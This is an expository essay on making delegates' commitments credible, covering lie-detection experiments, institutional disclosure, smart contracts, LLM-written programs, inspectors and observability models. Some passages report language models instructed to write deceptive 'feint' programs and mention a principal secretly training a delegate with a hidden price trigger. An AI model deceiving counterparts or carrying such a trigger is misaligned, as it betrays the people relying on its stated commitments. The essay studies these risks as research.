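Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the best-known experiment in 1993. They put 99 students in groups of three strangers and told them they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. A player who defected against a cooperator earned $3 and left the other with nothing, while mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1. The groups talked for 30 minutes and could promise to cooperate, though nothing enforced the promises. Each student then chose privately and predicted the choices of the other two. Their 198 predictions were more accurate than chance, even though anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative.

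*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar experiments and combines their results with those of the original and of replications by Jeannette Brosig (2002) and by Reed and colleagues (2012). It measures accuracy with an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of predicting cooperation were twice as high for partners who went on to cooperate as for those who defected, and a ratio of 1 means that the predictions did not distinguish between the two groups.

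| Experiment | People | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | 99 | 198 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | Above chance |
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes, pairs | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
| Reed and colleagues | 158 | 158 | 10 minutes, pairs | Above chance |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
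| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |
| All six combined | | | | 2.19 (1.34–3.57) |

If half the partners cooperate and people predict cooperation half the time, an odds ratio of 2.19 means that people are right about 60% of the time. That is better than the 54% for lies, but the results vary between experiments more than chance would explain, and one of the six found no ability at all. Sparks and colleagues suggest that the larger groups in that experiment may have made the conversations less informative. They also left out players who openly said they would defect, whose partners always believed them and were always correct.

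Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, got a much more negative result. They had 105 students talk in groups of three for 10 minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Each student then received $3 for each partner and could either keep it or give that partner double the amount. The students gave the money in 66% of these decisions, but their predictions of one another's choices were no better than chance. Another 105 students watched videos of the conversations. Viewers who knew about the game beforehand did no better than chance. Those who didn't know came close to beating chance, but were significantly accurate only about people of the opposite sex. Crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face, which earlier research had linked to untrustworthiness, didn't predict keeping the money either.

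The main difference is probably whether the game was announced. Manson and colleagues argue that once players know about the game and can make promises, predicting defection becomes detecting lies. That is a good reason to doubt that people can sense a stranger's general character, the question they cared about. But the announced games are more like a negotiation, where both sides know what they are there to discuss, and in those games people have at least a modest ability to predict each other.

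The players in these experiments were all deciding for themselves, however. A delegate's behaviour also depends on a principal who isn't in the room, and reading the delegate, whether human or AI, shows at most what the delegate knows. Suppose the board that wants Schelling's house tells its agent that $16,000 is the limit, but privately plans to approve $19,000 if the seller holds out. The agent reports the limit in good faith, and even a flawless lie detector would pass him. A principal can do the same with an AI delegate by writing a false limit into its instructions and changing it later.

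### What institutions showed the other side

When the stakes are high, people rarely rely on reading a delegate's face. Laws, documents and long careers have revealed some facts about human delegates, but each has left out something a counterpart would want to know.

Executive pay comes closest to the manager's bonus in the duopoly. Companies with shares on American stock exchanges generally have to publish what they pay their top executives each year and explain how they set the bonuses, so a rival can learn whether a chief executive's bonus depends on profit, sales or the share price. But the report comes out after the year it describes, and the rules let companies withhold specific performance targets if publishing them would cause competitive harm. The rules also don't cover most managers further down, some of whom set prices. A rival can therefore learn roughly what the top executives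 are rewarded for, but often not enough to calculate how the firm will respond to a price cut next month.

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to act for them. A buyer's lawyer can ask to see it before signing, and it may show that the delegate is authorised to sell a house. It usually doesn't give the lowest price the owner would accept, which the owner tells the delegate privately. The law tends to protect outsiders from limits they couldn't see. In common-law countries, if an owner lets a buyer reasonably believe that the delegate has full authority to sell, an instruction not to go below some price generally won't get the owner out of the sale unless the buyer knew about it.

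Diplomacy has a written version of the same rule. A diplomat presents credentials to show that he represents his government, and may carry a document called full powers, which authorises him to sign a treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't escape a treaty by showing that its representative exceeded a specific restriction on his authority, unless it told the other negotiating states about the restriction before he agreed. A diplomat's instructions normally stay secret, and the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects official correspondence from inspection.

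Governments have good reason to keep secret what they tell their delegates, because the other side can hold out for the largest concession the instructions allow. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan wanted its fleet of large warships to be 70% as big as the American one. American codebreakers read cables in which Tokyo told its delegation that it could accept 60% if it had to. The Americans held out for 60% and got it. Revealing instructions does strengthen a delegate if they forbid him to give way.

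Principals have sometimes avoided the problem by committing themselves without a delegate. Leskelä mentions companies that make investments they can't reverse, and armies that mobilise troops who would be too costly to recall. Everyone can see a new factory, but such moves can express only simple commitments. They can't express, for example, a promise to lower a tariff if the other side lowers two of its own and inspectors confirm it.

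A delegate's career and reputation show how they have behaved before and give them something to lose. Bond and DePaulo point out that people often discover lies long after hearing them, and then avoid the liar and warn others. A lawyer who misleads opponents in one case may be distrusted in later ones. This helps explain how human delegation can work even though people are bad at spotting lies as they hear them.

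Leskelä doubts that a counterpart learns much from repeated dealings when the stakes keep rising. An agent who plans a betrayal will be honest while little is at stake and wait for the deal that matters most, so a diplomat's honesty over twenty minor tariffs may be weak evidence of what he will do over a border. A reader of the forum version thinks this argument undermines itself, because if honesty in small matters were such weak evidence, fewer schemers would bother with it, and it would become stronger evidence again until the two effects balanced. The reader also notes that early dealings let both sides divide an important outcome into many small steps, so that they still have future dealings worth protecting.

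The reader's other point counts against AI delegates. People find it hard to switch between honesty and lying, which helps make their past honesty informative. Among very different kinds of minds, a signal could mean almost anything. Constant lying about small things could even be a conventional sign of honesty about large ones. An AI delegate may have a much longer record than any lawyer, since the same model can act for thousands of principals, but that record may be a less reliable guide to how it will behave in a new situation. Even a spotless record doesn't show what instructions a person or a model is acting on now.

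### Whether algorithms face a stricter standard

Philosophers and legal scholars have had a similar argument about algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and co-authors, argues that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer justifies a refusal by giving reasons, such as the applicant's debts, and isn't expected to explain what happened in her brain. Zerilli and co-authors think explanations of algorithms should aim at the same level. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance" for explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals instead of internal machinery.

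Jon Kleinberg and co-authors argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. Someone who suspects a human recruiter of bias can't rerun the decision with the applicant's race changed, and the recruiter may not know his own motives. An investigator can rerun an algorithm, and can examine the data its designers used and the goal they gave it. The researchers accept that the algorithm itself may be opaque, and say that these benefits depend on laws that make firms keep the relevant records and open them to examination.

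Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard of transparency in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022). They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and apply their arguments to automated transport, among other things. Driving shows why such a view is plausible. Other road users have long experience of how tired or drunk people drive, and can allow for it. If a car's network misreads an unusual pattern of light that no human would notice, saying that the car believed the road was clear doesn't tell anyone when the mistake will happen again, and every car with the same software may make it.

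The experiments on lying support Zerilli and co-authors' view that people are less transparent than they seem. But a counterpart needs to predict behaviour, and a reason can justify behaviour without helping to predict it. "My client can't afford more" is a good reason for refusing a price, but the seller's chance of telling whether it is true is little better than even. When human reasons do help to predict behaviour, they do so partly because people who give the same reason tend to act alike. Leskelä's worry about unfamiliar minds applies here, since a network could give the same reason and act quite differently.

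Kleinberg and co-authors have the stronger argument about what an examiner can do, since no court can rerun a recruiter the way it can rerun an algorithm. But they assume an investigator with legal powers, which a counterpart in a negotiation usually lacks. The principal also has a good reason to refuse access. A seller who could rerun a buyer's delegate as often as he liked would raise his price until the delegate stopped accepting.

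## The case for making only part of the delegate readable

A buyer who doesn't want the seller to rerun his delegate can keep the delegate closed and show only the part that restricts it. Suppose a neural network negotiates for Schelling's house, but a ten-line program controls the account that holds the money and blocks any payment above $16,000. The seller can confirm the limit by reading the program, so he doesn't need to understand the network, whatever arguments it produces.

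This middle position relies on short programs usually being readable, even though large neural networks are opaque. It also draws on the old practice of limiting what an agent can do, as when a board authorises its agent to spend at most $16,000, without making his mind any easier to read. The payment program would bind a human agent just as well, so part of the gain comes from software in general rather than from AI.

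### The mechanism and its surroundings

The seller in this example has to trust both the mechanism and its surroundings. Trusting the mechanism means trusting that the ten lines do what they appear to do and that the computer runs them correctly. The surroundings matter because the cap binds the buyer only if the network has no second account to pay from and nobody can replace the program later.

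He can test the mechanism, and for some programs he can prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. He learns about the surroundings less exactly, from the law, the buyer's reputation and common sense. However carefully he checks the ten lines, he won't learn about a second account from them.

Two failures in cryptocurrency show the difference. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly). The fund's code paid out a withdrawal before it recorded the payment. In 2016, an attacker's program exploited this to withdraw the same money repeatedly before the balance changed, draining about $50 million. The mechanism was faulty, and an attempt to prove the code correct might have exposed the error. Most of Ethereum's operators then reversed the result by adopting a new version of the ledger that gave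 investors their money back.

The designers of UST, a currency on the Terra blockchain, meant it to stay worth $1. Anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of a second currency, LUNA, which the system created on demand. This worked as long as people wanted LUNA. In 2022 they stopped wanting it, and holders rushed to exchange their UST. The system created more and more LUNA to pay them, the price of LUNA collapsed, and about $45 billion of market value disappeared in under a week. The code did what its designers had specified. Someone who checked every line would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in assuming that LUNA would keep its value. A well-drafted guarantee from a company that later goes bankrupt fails in much the same way.

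Terra is the more worrying case for delegation, because making the code easier to read helps only with errors like The DAO's.

### Delegates that anyone can read

Both systems relied on smart contracts, which are programs that a blockchain stores and runs. These contracts are probably the closest thing in everyday use to the theory's readable delegates. A smart contract can hold its owner's money, trade with it and respond to other contracts. The network's computers all run the stored code, so the owner can't simply show a counterpart one program and run another.

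The blockchain stores bytecode, a list of machine instructions that people find hard to follow. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) explains that developers therefore publish their original source code and verify on public websites that it matches the bytecode. Publishing is voluntary. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2025) found that about 15% of the 50,000 most active contracts on Ethereum are closed-source, so about 85% have published source code.

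Those 50,000 are a small part of the 60,251,064 contracts that *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) counts on Ethereum by June 2023. The share with published source may be quite different among the less active contracts. But many contracts are exact copies of others, so anyone who has read the source of one has in effect read all its copies.

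Owners who keep their code closed are often those with the most to lose from showing it. Yang and colleagues studied 6,554 closed-source trading bots, which find profitable trades and carry them out for their owners. Six of the ten most active bots also have code that is scrambled to some degree. Some practitioners consider this necessary because a rival who understood the bot could trade just ahead of it. A house buyer hides his highest price for a similar reason. Despite the secrecy, the researchers' software found weaknesses in 1,046 of the bots and produced working attacks on 394. Publishing the code is also risky, because attackers can now use language models to search it for flaws.

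Even readable code may not be permanent. An owner can set up a proxy, a small contract at a fixed address that passes every request to a second contract containing the rules. If the owner can point the proxy at a different contract, they can change the rules without changing the address.

Fairly few contracts work this way. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) covered all 50 million contracts up to September 2022 and found that 14.2% were proxies. About a third of those allow upgrades, or 4.6% of all contracts. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) puts the figure at 3% of 44 million. Owners seldom change the rules, either. According to *Proxion* (2024), 99.7% of proxies have never switched to new rules, though many of these can't switch at all. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found that 583 of the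 32,186 proxies it studied, or 1.8%, had switched.

Even if owners rarely change the rules, a counterpart should worry that they can, since the deal in which an owner does so may be the one that matters. The owner may also change. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* identifies 334 upgradeable contracts for which different owners carried out upgrades. But an upgrade leaves a public record on the blockchain, so a counterpart who looks again just before dealing can see it, unlike the duopolist's secret revision of his order from 6 units to 4.5.

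### A language model writes the program

Smart contracts mostly follow rules that people wrote in advance. A language model could instead write a new program for each bargain, show it to the other side, and let the program play the game. The model would still be opaque, but it would take no further part.

This works only if the other side can understand the program. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament whose entrants could read one another's source code. They analyzed it so badly that the top three finishers were ones that ignored the code and played randomly.

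Language models are much better readers. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had them predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments removed and informative class names replaced. It was still right 84% of the time when every name was replaced with a random string, so it was mostly following the logic rather than the names. Mistral Small, a weaker model, was right 40% of the time when it answered immediately and 80% when it reasoned first. Programs that used random numbers were harder for the models to predict.

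One error in eight cases is quite a lot for a yes-or-no question, though newer models would probably make fewer. A counterpart could also answer the test's question by running the program, at least if the program doesn't use random numbers. Reading matters more for predicting what a program would do against opponents nobody has thought to try, which the test doesn't measure.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had one model, Kimi K2, write programs for two games. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. A player gains a point by taking a coin of their own colour and loses two when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing. After every ten-round game, each writer saw the results and the other's last program, then wrote a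 new one. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, with ten games per run.

The writers came in three types. The researchers told one type to maximise its payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, another to deceive where that helped, and a third just to maximise its payoff. A second language model, GPT-4o, then classified the programs:

| Writer's instructions | Programs it tended to write |
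|---|---|
| Avoid deception | Mostly defences against the opponent's last program, with some copying of its logic and little exploitation |
| Deceive where useful | The most attempts at exploitation, and nearly all the feints (programs designed mainly to mislead) |
| Maximise payoff | A mixture of exploitation and defence |

After the first game, only 9.9% of the programs showed no reaction to what the opponent had last written. The deceptive writers gained a little from the honest ones but didn't substantially outscore their opponents overall.

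These results give the middle position modest support. They show that a language model can write a program that responds sensibly to another program. They also show that a program can be written to mislead its reader, so publishing the code doesn't rule out deception. In simulations where the more successful types of writer became more common, the Coin Game always ended with only plain payoff-maximisers. The Prisoner's Dilemma could settle on either the honest type or the deceptive one.

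The programs also examined their opponent's code most in the first game and then relied increasingly on its past moves, much as people do with delegates they can't read. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler too, and were often variants of "cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move".

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, reached the same idea from machine learning. They wanted each delegate to choose its policy based on the other's, and they explain why two neural networks can't easily do this by exchanging weights. A network that takes millions of weights as input has to be large, and a network that reads that one has to be larger still. The weights also have no fixed meaning, because swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's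 behaviour.

They solve this by writing each policy as source code. A language model, again o4-mini, reads the other side's program, writes a reply, and improves it using error messages and scores from trial games. The two sides take turns.

In three small games where both players receive the same payoff, the programs quickly found the best outcome. In a harder task, where two players had to collect food together on a grid, results varied a lot from one revision to the next, and some programs crashed. Because the players in all these games wanted the same thing, neither had a reason to mislead the other. The experiments show that language models can adapt one program to another, but they provide little evidence about whether a wary counterpart should trust the program it receives.

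### Training a delegate in full view

Another way to make part of the delegate checkable is to open its training and leave the finished network closed. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for one bargain while the other side watches. The two sides might agree on the data, the training code and the reward, and the observer could then follow the process or repeat it. Both could keep a copy of the result.

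The observer learns something closer to the manager's bonus formula than to the manager's policy. He knows which behaviour training rewarded, but the network may have learned a different rule that earned the same rewards, and the two rules may lead to different behaviour in a situation that training never covered. Watching the training does make it harder for the principal to secretly teach the network something extra, such as accepting $19,000 if the seller uses a certain phrase. With a human delegate, the nearest equivalent would be to sit in on all of a lawyer's briefings, and even then the observer would have missed the lifetime of experience the lawyer had before them.

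Developers usually build an AI delegate from a large model that they have already trained at great expense, then add a shorter stage of training for the task. A counterpart who watches only the second stage misses most of what shaped the network. Training the delegate from scratch would avoid this, but would probably make it much less capable.

Making the reward readable can also reveal too much. If the reward equals the house's value to the buyer minus the price, the seller learns that the buyer values the house at $20,000. If it only penalises prices above $16,000, the seller learns the limit but not the buyer's valuation. Making the whole delegate readable therefore suits a principal who wants to commit to a simple limit better than one who wants the delegate to weigh many private considerations.

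### An inspector who reports only a verdict

A principal can keep even more private by letting a trusted inspector examine the whole delegate and report only whether a single claim is true, such as "it will not pay more than $16,000". The principal should choose the claim, because a seller who could ask about every price in turn would soon find the delegate's real limit.

A human auditor who vouches for a buyer's income reads accounts that follow known rules, but an inspector of neural networks has no such rules to rely on. Leskelä considers using an AI system far more capable than those networks to inspect them. Several parties would build it together, so that none could secretly bias it. It would verify commitments but not punish anyone for breaking them, which might make it acceptable to parties who disagree about what the rules should be.

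Leskelä isn't sure that greater ability would be enough. She notes that people are far more intelligent than salamanders, but nobody could predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain. The inspector would probably have to rely partly on the delegate's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour, much the same evidence people use to judge character. The inspector would also have to keep improving as the delegates did, and the effort might outweigh what the parties gain from trusting each other. She thinks they might need the inspector only for a transitional period, until they had settled their most valuable agreements.

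Her less demanding alternative uses existing trust. Suppose A can trust B because they share many components, and B can trust C because they have a long history together. A and C can then deal through B. This works only if B is both honest with A and a good judge of C, and each further link in the chain adds a chance of error.

With an inspector, the counterpart has to trust the inspector instead of the delegate, which helps when the inspector has more to lose from lying or serves both sides. But even a correct verdict applies only to the delegate that the inspector examined. Showing that the same delegate is now running requires further evidence, such as attestation (a signed statement from hardware about which software it has loaded) or a cryptographic proof.

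### Acting around the readable part

The main objection is that a rule short enough to read may leave out too much of the bargain. Suppose the seller of the house agrees to a price of $16,000 if the buyer also takes the curtains for $3,000. The payment program approves the first payment, and the network makes the second from another account. A seller who expects this will hold out for the extra $3,000, and the cap does not commit the buyer to anything. The program could cover every account, but the network might then offer a favour instead of money. Closing each loophole makes the program longer and harder to check.

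Leskelä expects that simple automatic mechanisms couldn't represent most interesting contracts. She adds that however reliable a mechanism is, the intelligent agent can still get around it by arranging its surroundings. She sees the same problem in dividing a delegate into separate modules, since an agent could use a trustworthy module in an untrustworthy way.

One reply is to bind the moves or the payoffs and leave the network's reasoning unconstrained. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 3. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0. Each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither has to inspect the other's reasoning or code.

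Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested such contracts on six language models, which they told to maximise their own points. They also tested mediators. A mediator's plan is public, and it makes the move for any player who delegates to it. For example, it might cooperate if everyone has delegated and defect otherwise, which makes it a shared version of the flexible lawyer. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. Across four games, the researchers scored the average outcome from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates):

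| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% |
| Players see a new partner's past moves | 32% |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% |
| Public mediator | 70% |
| Payment contract | 80% |

Most of the models defected consistently when nothing bound them, so these gains came from the mechanisms. In a simulated population where the more successful models became more common, both mediators and contracts brought the score close to 100%. Weaker models had more trouble. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, averaged only 24% with mediators.

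This is good evidence that opaque delegates can cooperate through a small public mechanism. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the experiment left no room for hidden actions. The games listed every possible move, and the experimenters' software enforced every payment. People have also long used this kind of solution, in the form of deposits and penalty clauses, with human delegates they couldn't read.

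Glass instead replies that the rule can be written in ordinary language, where a short text can cover much more than a short program. He argues that if a program sends its opponent's code to an AI for a summary and then acts on the summary, the program is hardly needed. In his game, one player decides whether to share a sum equally or take it all, and each player's strategy is a document of at most 1,000 tokens (several hundred words) that the others can read. A language model reads both documents and decides what the first player's strategy requires.

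Nine strategies produced 81 such decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 made them first, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 and Claude Fable 5 with 78. The winning strategy, Mirror, shares with anyone who would share with it. The two strategies that ignored the other player's document, one always sharing and the other always taking, came last. A strategy lost about five times as much when another player refused to share with it as it saved by refusing to share, so a cooperative player had good reason to write clearly enough not to be misread.

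The agreement between the judges is impressive, but it covers only nine tidy documents, and a principal with money at stake might write one that different judges would interpret differently. The text also doesn't always determine the move. When two copies of Mirror meet, both sharing and both taking are consistent with it. The judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge and not to the strategies. A counterpart who has read both documents therefore still needs to know how the judge will interpret them, and the judge is an opaque neural network. The document binds the player only because the judge's decision is the move. If the delegate made its own moves, it could publish one strategy and follow another.

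Simple readable mechanisms may also suit threats better than trade. Leskelä points out that complicated verification needs the other side's cooperation, which the target of a threat can refuse. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract that obliges him to carry out his threat. A crude automatic device needs no such cooperation, and can implement "pay or I destroy this" much more easily than it can a detailed trade agreement. The target still has to know about the device. Leskelä notes that the Soviet Union presumably built automatic systems to launch nuclear retaliation with minimal human involvement, but that it told outsiders little about them.

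## How much observation a commitment needs

Most counterparts can observe a commitment only in part, through evidence such as an informant's report, a few dozen earlier deals or an auditor's rough grade. Nobody is likely to observe an AI delegate perfectly, so it matters whether almost perfect observation of a commitment is almost as good as perfect observation. Economists have given nearly opposite answers to that question.

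### A report that is right 99% of the time

In a simplified version of the duopoly, the owner can order either 6 units or 4, and the rival can make either 3 or 4. Nobody can change the order once the owner has given it.

| | Rival makes 3 | Rival makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner orders 6 | Owner 18, rival 9 | Owner 12, rival 8 |
| Owner orders 4 | Owner 20, rival 15 | Owner 16, rival 16 |

If the rival sees the order, the owner orders 6 and earns 18. Suppose instead that the rival gets a report of the order that is right 99% of the time. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

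Suppose everyone expects an order for 6. The rival is already sure of this before he reads the report, so if it shows 4, he assumes it is the one wrong report in a hundred and still makes 3. The owner can then order 4 and earn 20, so he won't order the expected 6. Ordering 4 is an equilibrium, because a rival who expects 4 makes 4 whatever the report shows, and the owner's best order is then 4. If neither player randomises, this is the only equilibrium. The owner earns 16, the same as if the rival had seen nothing, and he would earn no more if the report were right 99.99% of the time.

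This is awkward for optimists about AI delegates, since any real inspection has some error rate. But Bagwell's result depends on a rival who refuses to accept even a tiny loss. When the owner always orders 6, a rival who believes every report makes 4 instead of 3 one time in a hundred. Each mistake costs him 1 of the 9 he would otherwise earn, an average loss of 0.01.

### Owners who are not quite predictable

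The restriction to players who don't randomise is crucial. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which the players randomise and the outcome is close to that of full commitment when the noise is small.

In the duopoly, the owner orders 6 with probability 99% and 4 with probability 1%. A report of 4 is now as likely to be true as false, so the rival can't dismiss it. The rival makes 3 after every report of 6 and about 49% of the time after a report of 4, which makes the two orders equally profitable for the owner. The owner earns 17.97 on average, compared with 18 under perfect observation. If the report is wrong 10% of the time, he still earns 17.60.

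This equilibrium is slightly strange because the owner gains nothing by choosing those exact odds, yet the arrangement fails unless he does. In a third equilibrium, he orders 6 only 1% of the time and earns 16.03. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of why rational players would settle on the equilibrium that favours the owner, but economists don't agree on how to select among equilibria.

The reply extends to games with several leaders and followers. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, find that for almost any payoffs in such games, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation survives small noise in observation. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, finds an exception when the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier who sets its price. The equilibria with noise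 then do not come close to the outcome with perfect observation.

The owner doesn't have to randomise on purpose if his delegate is a little unreliable. Suppose the owner orders 6 but the delegate makes 4 by mistake 2% of the time, and the rival's report, which now covers actual output, is wrong 1% of the time. A report of 4 is then true about two times in three, so the rival's best policy is to believe every report, and the owner's best response is to order 6. A small amount of randomness, which sceptics count against neural networks as delegates, here gives the counterpart a reason to take the evidence seriously, as long as the delegate's mistakes are more common than errors in the evidence.

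Private information can have the same effect, as Giovanni Maggi pointed out in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (1999). Suppose the owner can order any quantity, and each season he has a private reason, such as a tax credit or a repair bill, to make slightly more or less. These adjustments average out to zero. The rival can no longer be sure of the order in advance, so he learns something from the report. Let w be the share of the variation in the reports that comes from real differences in output, with the rest coming from error. If the output differences and the errors both follow bell curves, the average order is 12/(3 − w).

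The formula gives 6, the order with perfect observation, when w is 1, and 5.7 when w is 0.9. In Bagwell's case, the owner has no private reasons, so any variation in the reports, however small, is all error. That makes w equal to 0, and the formula gives 4. Delegates usually act on information the counterpart lacks, so this reply probably covers more real cases than the one about deliberate randomising.

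### When looking costs money

A rival might be able to see the order perfectly, but only by paying to do so, perhaps by hiring an expert to examine the delegate. If he is sure the order is for 6, paying even a cent to check is a waste, so he doesn't look, and the owner orders less.

With only two possible orders, the owner can again preserve the commitment by randomising. Suppose looking costs the rival 0.01. If the owner orders 4 one time in a hundred, looking is just worth the cost. The rival looks half the time, and the owner earns the full 18.

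John Morgan and Felix Várdy show in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that this rescue fails in many standard games, including the usual version of the duopoly, where the owner can order any quantity. However often the rival looks, the owner then has a single best order, so he never randomises. The rival can work out that order and has no reason to pay to look, so payoffs are the same as if nobody could look. Morgan and Várdy add that the value of commitment returns if players are boundedly rational, meaning that they sometimes make mistakes but make the more harmful ones less often.

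The form of the cost of observation also matters. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies contests in which the second player chooses how precise a signal to pay for, and finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

The money and expertise needed to observe an AI delegate may matter more than errors in observation. Even if a model's weights are published, a counterpart who already feels sure of what they would show may not bother to analyse them.

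### What people did in the laboratory

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on students in Berlin. They used a game much like the one in the table above, with payoffs between 0.80 and 6.40 German marks. Three groups of 40 economics students played five rounds each, half as leaders and half as followers, and nobody met the same opponent twice. In one group, the follower saw the leader's choice. In the others, the follower got a report of it that was right 99% or 90% of the time. The students drew numbered chips from an urn to determine when the report was wrong. Another 22 students played ten rounds with the 90% reports.

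| Reports | Leaders who committed, first round | Last round | Games with the full-commitment outcome | Games with the no-commitment outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| Right 99% of the time | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| Right 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| Right 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

When 10% of reports were wrong, most leaders began by playing as Bagwell's theory predicts, but they learned to commit because followers mostly believed the reports. In the games with errors, followers who received a report of commitment acted against it in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders committed more often with 1% errors than with none. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, since the students with perfect reports understood the game by the second round and some began switching for variety.

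The experiment provides good evidence against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players. It provides less evidence about the step his argument depends on, in which a follower who is sure the leader has committed dismisses a contrary report, because such reports became rare once most leaders were committing. The students also had only two choices each, and Huck and Müller expect that with more choices, play might settle between the two outcomes. In a follow-up, *The quality of the signal matters*, Müller concluded that the results came from the quality of the reports, not from followers knowing that the leader had moved first.

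In a 2004 experiment by Morgan and Várdy, followers could pay to see the leader's move. Leaders kept most of their advantage when the price was low and lost it when the price was high. Followers looked less often as the price rose, but their choices didn't match the equilibrium probabilities even when it was low.

People treat decent evidence as roughly true, so imperfect visibility is much more valuable than Bagwell's theory predicts. A more calculating counterpart, human or AI, might be less trusting.

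### Watching a delegate that acts at random

In Bagwell's model, the rival gets one report of one fixed order, but some of the most useful commitments are to probabilities. A tax office, for example, audits a certain share of returns without announcing which ones. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) show in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that a leader who can commit to probabilities does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment.

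A commitment to act with a certain probability is harder to demonstrate than a commitment to follow a fixed instruction, because a single audit is consistent with almost any audit rate. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that researchers who study security patrols treat the defender as committed because an attacker can watch for a long time and learn how often each target is guarded.

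Suppose a buyer's delegate inspects a random share of a supplier's deliveries. The supplier gains $100 by sending bad goods that nobody inspects, and loses $400 if the delegate catches him. Cheating stops paying when the delegate inspects 20% of deliveries. Each inspection costs the buyer $10, and a bad delivery that slips through costs her $200, so 20% is ideal if the supplier knows the odds exactly and is honest when cheating doesn't pay. Inspecting at that rate costs her an average of $2 per delivery.

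Now suppose the supplier doesn't know the odds of inspection. He watches a number of deliveries, assumes the share inspected is the true rate, and cheats if that share is below 20%.

| Deliveries watched | True inspection rate | Chance that he sees less than 20% | Buyer's average cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 46% | $75.60 |
| 100 | 30% | 0.9% | $4.20 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 49% | $80.00 |
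| 1,000 | 24% | 0.1% | $2.60 |

If she inspects at a rate of exactly 20%, watching her for longer doesn't help, because the share he sees still falls below 20% almost half the time. Inspecting slightly more than 20% nearly solves the problem, and the more he watches, the smaller the margin she needs.

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, prove general versions of both findings. In most games where the ideal commitment is random and the players' interests aren't directly opposed, even infinitesimal uncertainty spoils that commitment. But if the leader shifts her odds slightly towards the safe side, her payoff approaches the ideal as observations accumulate. They also find that a leader can gain only a little by misleading followers about her odds.

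Their followers learn from what they see, whereas Bagwell's rival dismisses it because it already knows what a rational leader would do. They also take for granted that the leader will stick to some fixed odds. Both assumptions favour the leader.

Copying an AI inspector lets a supplier collect observations quickly. A supplier who watches a human inspector gets one observation per delivery, so a thousand may take years, and the inspector's habits may change in the meantime. A supplier with a copy of an AI inspector can run it on a thousand trial deliveries in an afternoon and reset it after each one. In the example, the buyer could then lower the inspection rate from 30% to 24% and still be safe. This assumes that the copy behaves in trials as the original does with real deliveries.

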